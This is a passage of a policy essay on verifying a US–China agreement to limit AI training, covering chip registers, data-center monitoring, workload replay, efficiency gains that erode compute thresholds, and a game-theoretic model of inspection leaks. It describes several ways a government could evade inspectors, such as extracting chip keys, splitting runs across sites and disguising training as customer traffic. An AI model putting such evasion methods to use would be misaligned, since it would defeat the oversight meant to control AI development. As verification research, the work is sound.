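Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and by the end of the decade it could routinely count silos by satellite.

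Vaynman later proposed another explanation with Tristan Volpe of the Naval Postgraduate School. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) notes that American intelligence reported as early as 1962 that it had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities. But the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so analysts could not count missiles by counting launch pads. The military then put its missiles in hardened underground silos at isolated bases, while space rockets became larger and continued to fly from a few well-known centers. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and Vaynman and Volpe think better cameras contributed little to this.

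The two explanations are compatible, because a photograph is useful only if it is clear enough and shows something distinctive. Both changes happened in the same years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The growth of the Soviet missile force may have mattered as much as either. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and the earlier freeze would have kept it behind, but by 1972 it had caught up.

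If satellites made it possible to count missiles, governments should pay for better equipment to monitor AI hardware. But if missiles could be counted because they looked distinctive, engineers would have to make permitted AI hardware look or behave differently from forbidden hardware, for example by designing chips that run finished models well but train new ones badly.

Weapons can also become harder to identify by appearance over time. In 1966 American intelligence thought Moscow would have extreme difficulty hiding a program to put bombs in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that a ban on anti-satellite weapons include the American Space Shuttle.

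Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Technologies in this zone look the same in military and civilian use, and they are so widespread that inspectors would learn too much about other things. The zone includes drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Of these, only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

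However, their prediction is about military AI systems and the code inside them. Their study of 24 technologies deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, which most proposals for AI agreements would count.

### AI hardware against the same tests

| | Battleship | Missile silo | Large AI data center | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Usually | No |
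| Distinct from civilian equipment | Yes | Yes, by about 1970 | No | Partly |
| Who makes it | A few shipyards | The military | Many builders | Fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced |
| Time to build | Three years or more | More than a year | 4 to 12 months | Factories make millions a year |

Large data centers are easy to see, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be hard to tell from satellite images whether a building is an AI data center, an ordinary one, or even some other industrial building. The cooling equipment may be the best clue. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. For smaller sites, they would track the chips instead.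 Scher later worked on the Berkeley draft agreement.

Power draw makes large data centers easier to detect than small ones. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 50,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts, as much as a small city, and a utility would notice. A site with 5,000 would need 7 megawatts, which a large factory might use. The Berkeley draft begins to apply at 16 chips, which would use about as much power as 18 American homes.

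The supply of chips is easier to monitor. Because so few factories make the most advanced chips, inspectors could record each new one there and follow it to a data center. Scher and Thiergart would also track the lithography machines that print the smallest features. Tracking those machines would help less in monitoring China's current production, because Chinese factories already make AI chips with older machines, so inspectors would have to work inside those factories.

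Build time determines how much warning a rival gets. The record for a leading AI data center is four months, and Finke cites Epoch AI's figure of 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. To compare those times with a battleship's, suppose a rival has a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret construction project.

| Project | Build time | Chance it stays secret until finished | Monthly chance of discovery needed to match the battleship |
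|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 41 months | 1% | 10% |
| Gigawatt data center | 12 months | 28% | 30% |
| Fastest data center so far | 4 months | 66% | 66% |

The 10% figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any constant rate. Spies good enough to detect battleship construction would miss most projects that take four months. Finke also warns that construction may get faster.

Even these figures apply only if a cheater has to build something. A company could instead train a model on chips that now serve customers, much as an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Other countries would then have only the length of the training run, usually a few months, in which to detect it, and nobody outside the building would see a change. An agreement on training therefore can't rely on satellites as SALT I did.

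Nuclear fuel may be a better comparison than missiles. Like chips, it has civilian uses, and international inspectors track it through power plants and factories to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements had no known major failures. But those systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any undetected violations would be missing from the record.

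An earlier system of nuclear inspections repeatedly missed secret sites because it concentrated on the ones that countries had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and governments strengthened the system as a result.

Baker estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The estimate covers only large-scale AI development in data centers and assumes that developers could not get around the rules with ordinary consumer chips.

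### Checking a declared training run

Suppose that Beijing declares a training run on 20,000 chips as powerful as H100s, lasting 90 days at one site, and that American inspectors may check it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that the inspectors would have to confirm:

1. The run happened as declared.
2. The model, data and code followed the rules.
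3. The operator did not use the same chips for another large run.
4. China has no other large cluster that it failed to declare.

A cheater would falsify whichever claim was hardest to check, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. The proposed remedy is six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could check all four claims on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat every layer in use.

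Inspectors would begin by counting chips. The owner would give them a register of serial numbers, and they would look for a random sample of those chips on the racks. Cameras and guards at the entrances would then show whether anyone moved chips in or out, similar to the permanent monitoring of missile plants. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection is technically possible now because it needs access more than new technology.

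Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are between visits. A server at a known location can send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometers away. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key. If the owner can extract the key, another computer can answer in the chip's place. Existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from extracting it.

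To find undeclared data centers, inspectors would depend on satellite images, electricity records, suppliers' documents and spies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a government could put a data center underground, under water or inside another kind of building. The methods that were enough to verify SALT I would therefore play only a supporting role.

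The operator would log every job on its chips, and inspectors would then check that the jobs add up to the computing time available. Here, 20,000 chips running for 90 days provide 1.8 million chip-days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 90,000 remain unexplained. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 29,000 chip-days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the Berkeley draft bans training. The unexplained 5% could hide three runs of that size. If the threshold were 10²⁶ instead, the unexplained time would cover only about 3% of one run.

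The inspectors could check what the chips actually did by repeating part of the work. The operator would save copies of the model during training, along with the code and data. The inspectors would choose segments at random, run them again on computers that both governments trusted, and see whether the results roughly matched. They would not need to repeat much. If the operator had faked 5% of the segments, and repeating a faked segment reliably exposed it, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake by repeating 60 segments.

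An operator might defeat this method by inventing records that pass the test, so the inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes. The two governments would also have to build the trusted computers and guard them jointly, so that neither could tamper with the result or steal the other's secrets.

Repeating a declared job also reveals nothing about undeclared ones. Sensors could measure whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work required, but small undeclared jobs could fall within the margin of error. Scher and Thiergart add that an operator could make training look like ordinary service to customers by running it 20% slower. Devices that copy some of the traffic between chips would show more, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment surrounding the chips. Accurate monitoring could require one device per chip, or millions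 in total. One per rack would cost less but be less precise.

Security features inside the chips could provide the most complete information about how they are used. A chip could, for example, sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished chips. If the chips had to be replaced, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, research on one of the main proposals for attaching secure monitoring devices to chips received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

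Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler method for sites that are not supposed to train large models. It would divide a data center's chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer customers' questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together in the usual way. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the slow connections might also rule out image and video services, and new training methods might need less communication, which would weaken the limit.

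The last source of evidence is the people who work on the models. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Anyone on such a team might reveal a violation, either deliberately or by slipping up in an interview. Interviews need no new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. But a government could assign a secret training run to a small group of loyal, closely watched employees, and it would need fewer of them as AI took over more of the work. A Chinese engineer who spoke to American inspectors might also be prosecuted for spying unless Beijing had promised not to do so. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without a government's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them.

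The estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, except those in the last two rows, which come from Baker and colleagues. The secure device in the fourth row is a second processor sealed in a box with the AI chip. Opening the box would disable the chip.

| Method | Estimated time until ready | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Less than 1 year | Chips that nobody declared |
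| Monitoring of data center entrances | Less than 2 years | Undeclared sites |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Chips whose keys someone has extracted |
| Secure device attached to each chip | 2 to 3 years, including installation | Chips that inspectors can't find |
| Repeated workloads, sensors and network devices | No date; technical problems remain | Small jobs, and convincing fakes |
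| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation | Small, loyal teams |

The estimates in the first four rows, which date from November 2024, are of how long the work would take, not when it will be finished. According to Baker and colleagues, most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025.

The verification methods that are nearly ready mostly check what a country has declared. Hidden chip clusters are harder to detect, and early nuclear inspections failed at the similar task of detecting hidden nuclear facilities.

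### What would remain uncounted

Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and no central authority has tracked them. Sales records and the small number of manufacturers would help inspectors find many, but probably not all. A lost chip is hard to recover because, unlike nuclear material, it gives off no radiation, and from a distance it looks like any other computer part.

Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's high estimate of how many had reached China by the end of 2025 is more than five times its low estimate, which suggests how poorly outsiders can count China's chips today. A missile treaty would hardly have been possible with that much uncertainty. Even 1% of Epoch's median estimate would be 6,600 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in under five days if they were all in one cluster.

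Under a register, Chinese companies would also have to admit that they have chips the United States tried to keep from them. They would probably hide those chips unless Washington promised not to punish anyone or demand the chips back. Such an amnesty would be unpopular in Congress, but without it the count would miss many chips from the start.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips working for several months, and they do not claim it would catch anything smaller. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could split a forbidden run among data centers with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to cover fairly small sites.

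There could be too many sites to inspect. Epoch's figures imply that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 1% of it were in clusters of 16, that would make 1,250 sites. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, so visiting each site once at that rate would take 69 years. The 1% is a guess, but an AI agreement that covered clusters this small would need a much larger inspectorate than any US–Russian treaty had.

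A higher threshold would make the inspectors' job far easier. The same 6,600 smuggled chips would need about 12 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors could ignore a cluster of that size, just as the Admiralty ignored small excesses in tonnage. But better software may eventually let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations than any such threshold.

On present evidence, whether chips and data centers can be counted well enough depends on what the agreement requires. Within a few years, the United States could probably verify an agreement to give notice of the very largest training runs at known sites, if China admitted inspectors and both governments paid for the equipment. It could not now verify a ban on training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, because too many chips are uncounted and a small number of them would be enough to break the ban.

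### What a joint trial could show

The United States and the Soviet Union settled this kind of question by experiment during the Cold War. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but Washington later doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that year.

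A trial for AI could use one data center in each country, with a few thousand chips and no sensitive work. For three months, the host would run ordinary jobs and occasionally slip in an undeclared training run. Visiting inspectors would try to detect these runs by using sensors, checking records and rerunning workloads. The most useful results would be how many runs they found, how long it took, and how often they raised a false alarm. Baker and colleagues recommend similar pilot programs, after which top security experts would try to defeat the equipment before anyone mass-produces it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential testing of models with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but nobody in that project was trying to cheat on behalf of a government.

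Finding hidden clusters needs a separate test, which the United States could run without China. One agency would move 5,000 registered chips to an unannounced site and start using them. A second agency would have four months to find them without the first's help. If the second agency failed at home, where it could question suppliers and get court orders, it would be unlikely to succeed in China. Success at home would be weaker evidence that it could find clusters in China, because the whole Chinese state could help conceal them.

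## Whether progress in software would escape the limits

Even inspectors who found every chip could only count operations, while governments fear what a finished model can do. The number of nuclear warheads remained a fairly good guide to the danger they posed, since a warhead that Russia kept under START I could do about as much damage in 2001 as in 1991. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will probably produce a much more capable model in 2028 than it did in 2025, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

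Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that missile inspectors had better instruments. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is not yet a measure of a model's dangers that all experts would accept.

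### More efficient algorithms and better data

Researchers measure efficiency by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about three times a year, but for running models rather than training them. It tracked the falling price of running open models and excluded the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware.

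Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale and calculates how much of each model's capability its training compute does not explain. It estimates that efficiency rose about ninefold a year among the models with the best software of their time, with a range of 3 to 40. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his best guess to tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate, 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the Berkeley draft. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

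Such lines are often based on only a few models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year would imply that training becomes more than 200 million times as efficient.

Ho also doubts that algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not that different. He attributes much of the gain to better data, such as carefully filtered text and artificial examples aimed at particular skills. Nobody has a separate annual rate for gains from better data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that changes in model design mattered most in contests to train a small language model quickly.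 But the rules fix the training text, so the contests could not have shown a gain from better data.

A cap on the size of training runs would also slow software progress if the best ideas pay off mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth the size of the runs that the Berkeley draft would ban.

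### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a model on answers written by a better one, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that this reduces the compute needed severalfold for a broad range of skills, and more for narrow ones. This is a saving on each model, not an annual rate. A Chinese model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%.

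About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of the stronger model's output are enough. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The draft requires notice only above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would not learn of this training. The smaller model's original training took far more computation, but it is already done and anyone can download the result.

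Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, because a student model rarely surpasses its teacher in every area. An agreement that stopped everyone from training stronger models would therefore limit what followers could learn. Exempting one powerful American model would weaken that limit if its developer sold access to it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

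### More computation at the time of use

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a skill that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ because the model does more work on each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 2023 calculation by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training can cut the compute needed at the time of use about tenfold. Early reasoning models instead use more compute when answering, because they write out long chains of thought first. On tests of science and mathematics, they did as well as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the compute, according to a 2025 estimate that Epoch AI lists.

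The thresholds governments have set for AI models don't count computation after training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶.

Barnett (2026) partly answers this in *The Closing Window*. If a model needs enormous computation to become dangerous, its operator will need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. This safeguard works better against mass use than against a government that wants one cyberweapon and can wait a week for the model's output. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor or restrict models in use. Companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen, but none was adequate against a technically advanced government that runs the model itself, which is the case a US–Chinese agreement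 would have to handle.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI can also speed up the search for better algorithms. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was doubling the speed of coding. His evidence ranged from a study that found a gain of 4% to 20%, which the researchers thought was too low, to an April survey in which Anthropic's staff put the gain at about fourfold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also found a rise in output at OpenAI, where the share of working days on which contributors to its Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code went from about 2% to 8% in a year.

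Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers still need chips for experiments. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up the work and putting it back together could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

Automated research is hard for inspectors to detect because it looks like any other use of a model. An intelligence agency might notice if fifty well-known scientists stopped publishing and moved to the same town, but nobody outside a data center would notice if some of its chips switched from answering customers to testing algorithms. Barnett says a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Scher and colleagues concede that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. They thought the models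 of August 2025 were too weak at research for this to matter much, but the 2026 figures make that assumption doubtful.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to produce on the day two governments sign an agreement. The table shows how many FLOP it would take later, and how many Nvidia H100 chips could do that computation in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed.

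| Years after signing | FLOP needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips | FLOP needed if efficiency rises tenfold each year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 10²³ | 32 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 | 10²² | 3 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 13 | 10²⁰ | 1, for three days |

A threshold of 10²⁴ would start with a tenfold safety margin, which would last about 2.1 years if efficiency tripled annually and one year if it rose tenfold annually. At the ends of Ho's range, it would last more than three years or about seven months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

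A cap on compute would still slow the leading companies, but it would delay a particular capability rather than prevent it. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined annual gain is fifteenfold. Freezing compute would leave only the threefold gain from efficiency, which is about 40% of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, about 60% of the pace would remain.

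Hardware makes the problem worse if both countries keep adding chips during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits two years to cheat, it needs fewer than six, because it has many more chips by then. In his example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal he was testing. Gan took his inputs from a scenario, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates.

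A treaty's cap on training operations would become a weaker limit on what models could do while the Senate deliberated, because software would keep improving. New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force. In that time, efficiency would improve 2.5-fold at the slower rate in the table and almost sevenfold at the faster one. START I took more than three years, enough for a fortyfold improvement even at the slower rate. An official could tell senators how many operations the treaty allowed, but could not honestly say what a model trained with them would be able to do by the end of a six-year Senate term.

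### Lowering the threshold over time

The simplest remedy is a threshold that falls over time. The two governments could write a schedule into the treaty, such as a cut of two-thirds every year, but if efficiency rose tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 37 times too high after three years. They could instead let an international body adjust the threshold. Under the Berkeley draft, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it.

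The United States accepted something similar in the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol lets its members speed up the agreed cuts without ratifying it again, and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. But in 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat some of the members' later decisions as binding American law, partly because doing so would raise doubts about handing legislative power to an international body.

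A falling threshold would forbid American companies to do next year what is legal this year. It would also require the government to report smaller and smaller clusters. If the draft's limit of 16 chips fell by two-thirds a year, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues don't want inspectors to monitor home computers, and doubt that they could.

### Limits on research

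They would therefore slow the research itself. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits of this kind. Under the draft, controlled research could continue, but governments would have to make it available to the international technical body for review. Banned research would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in both countries, track where they work, and place auditors inside certain organizations.

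By some measures, few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a promising new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

American law has some precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons design has been secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The government can also order inventors not to disclose a patent application that bears on national security. Until 1996 it treated encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a license.

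Each of these powers has raised questions under the First Amendment, which protects speech and publication. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never reviewed the nuclear secrecy rule. In the 1990s federal courts began to treat encryption source code as speech, and the government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court took up the question. A ban on AI papers would be harder to defend than nuclear secrecy, because most nuclear designers worked for the government from the start, while AI researchers have published their methods for decades. China would face far fewer legal obstacles to silencing its researchers, but Americans would find it hard to confirm that the research had stopped.

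Plan A instead makes research transparent during the pause. That avoids censorship, but American companies would have to show China the methods that help keep them ahead.

### Tests of finished models

Governments could also test what models can do and use compute only to decide which ones to test. Ansari favors using compute thresholds as this kind of first screen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

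Testing would require the United States to give Chinese evaluators some access to its companies' best models, or at least to the test results. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests inside a protected part of a chip, where only code that both governments had approved could run and neither government could copy the model or the test questions. The weak security of today's chips would be a problem for this too. Evaluators would also need proof that they had the model the developer actually uses, and they could miss an ability that the developer had trained the model to hide.

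Even a perfect test can detect a dangerous model only after it has been built. A government can watch a missile being cut up, but a company that deletes a dangerous model cannot prove that it kept no copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### The American record on cyber weapons

Cyber weapons pose the same difficulty more acutely, because they are software, with almost nothing to count. Russia first raised the subject at the United Nations in 1998 and later sought a treaty. By 2009 it was proposing a ban on secretly planting code in other countries' systems for use in a war. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which also asked governments to curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability.

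American officials refused a treaty on cyberattacks, arguing that the law of war already applied, that nobody could verify a ban, and that Russia and China wanted international approval for censorship. They preferred cooperation against criminals, and in 2006 the Senate consented to a binding convention on cybercrime that did not restrict military hacking.

The United States accepted non-binding rules on cyber operations. In 2013 it and Russia set up a hotline for cyber incidents. In 2015 it joined Russia, China and 17 other countries in endorsing eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to hack for trade secrets to help their own companies. Three months later, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States eventually charged Russian military intelligence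 officers over the attack. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy and water systems in order to disrupt them in a crisis.

The American advantage in hacking explains part of the refusal. The United States had some of the best hackers in the world and reportedly helped build Stuxnet, the program that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. The promise on trade secrets required little of the United States, which said it did not steal them for its companies, and still allowed ordinary spying. But advantage cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States still did not seek a treaty once Americans plainly felt vulnerable. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency, and Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election.

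The most likely explanation is that advantage influenced which cyber norms the United States wanted, and that the norms stayed voluntary because no one could verify compliance. The dispute over censorship might have prevented a treaty even if compliance could have been verified. By this precedent, Washington might accept a voluntary norm on AI research but would probably refuse a binding limit on algorithms. AI is better suited to arms control than cyber weapons are because it depends on chips, but only while compute remains a usable proxy for capability.

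### Whether compute still tracks capability

The most direct evidence would be an annual record of the smallest training run that had produced each of a fixed set of dangerous skills. If the size of these runs fell about threefold a year, governments could keep up for a while by revising the threshold, but they could not if it fell tenfold or dropped suddenly after a discovery. The record would need to include distilled models and report how much computation each model used per answer.

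Which companies reach new capabilities first is also worth watching. Epoch AI thinks that compute is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much compute as rivals. DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, but only after o1 had shown that the approach worked. If a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute reached an important new capability before them, the case for limiting compute would be much weaker.

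Two experiments could provide more evidence. Researchers could repeat the comparison of old and new designs with runs a thousand times larger, to see whether the best ideas need scale. A laboratory could also give two teams the same chips, cap their training runs at 10²² FLOP, and let only one of them use AI researchers. If that team kept finding efficiency gains much faster than the other, a cap on training would not limit the main source of progress.

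## Whether commercial AI can be inspected without giving away secrets

Inspectors would need more access to a data center to keep a threshold up to date or test a finished model than to count its chips. They would also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as who the customers are, how the company trains its models and which machines the armed forces use.

The trade-off between transparency and security is as old as nuclear arms control. In 1951 the CIA studied a possible census of American and Soviet forces and found that more thorough inspections would leave Moscow less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA recommended limiting the inspections, although it thought only unrestricted ones could make Moscow disclose everything.

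### How leaks can undo an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model the problem using two states, a host and a state that inspects it. The host could secretly arm, and the inspecting state could respond by arming too or by going to war. An agreement spares both of them that conflict. The inspecting state can share some of the benefit with the host as a reward for not arming, for example by conceding something in another dispute. If it catches the host cheating, it withdraws the reward.

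Without inspections, an agreement is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- S is the value that the agreement saves.
- G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than if the agreement collapsed.
- k is the cost of one period of secret work on the weapons.
- λ is the chance that this work succeeds within the period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded.
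- δ is how much the next period counts compared with the present one.

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit. The host loses its reward if the work succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapons, or if the work fails but the other side detects it.

With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 4, k = 0.1 and G = 10, the profit from cheating is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.1, or 0.85. If satellites and spies have a 10% chance of detecting the work, the penalty is 0.95 × 0.19 × 4, or 0.72. This is less than the profit, so the agreement fails. At 20%, the penalty rises to 1.06 and the agreement holds. The penalty equals the profit when the chance of detection is just under 14%.

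Suppose that satellites and spies have only a 10% chance of detecting a violation, and that inspectors would raise it to 20%. The agreement would hold if the inspectors learned only whether the host was complying. But they may also see where the host's defenses are weak, which would help their own government in an arms race or a war. That government would then have a better alternative to the agreement, so it would keep more of the saving for itself and have less left to reward the host. In the table, the leaked information helps the inspecting state without making the host any worse off.

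| Chance of detection | Value of the leak | Saving left for rewards | Penalty | Profit from cheating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | Fails |
| 20% | 0 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.85 | Holds |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Fails |
| 30% | 1 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.85 | Holds |
| 30% | 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Fails |

More inspection can make the agreement work only if it does not leak much more information. Once the leaked information is worth more than about 3.1, even certain detection would not help, because the two states' alternatives are together worth more than the total benefit the agreement can divide between them. The host can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, and the inspecting state can always exploit what it has learned.

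In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections leaked nothing, the two states could always reach an agreement, however large the gain from cheating, because the host could admit as many inspectors as needed. So even if secret AI development promised a decisive advantage, that alone would not rule out an agreement. Coe and Vaynman also extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect, as the United States and China would, and find that an agreement fails if leaks are too damaging to either one.

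However, Coe and Vaynman's model does not count the economic cost of restricting civilian technology to make monitoring easier. They point out that the powers of the 1920s could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but at a great cost to their economies. A cap on AI training would impose the same kind of cost, since it would apply to commercial models too.

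The paper's account of Iraq shows how leaks can ruin an inspection system. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had hidden the programs and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had the weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

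A neutral inspectorate therefore helps only if neither side can use it to spy. The case also suggests that Washington should be careful in interpreting a Chinese refusal. Beijing might close a data center to inspectors because it was hiding a training run, or because the same building processed surveillance data for the police.

### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

How much inspectors must see, and how much they learn by accident, depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies along two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, a close look at one use reveals a lot about others. For example, an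 inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed drones may learn how many military drones the country could build in a war.

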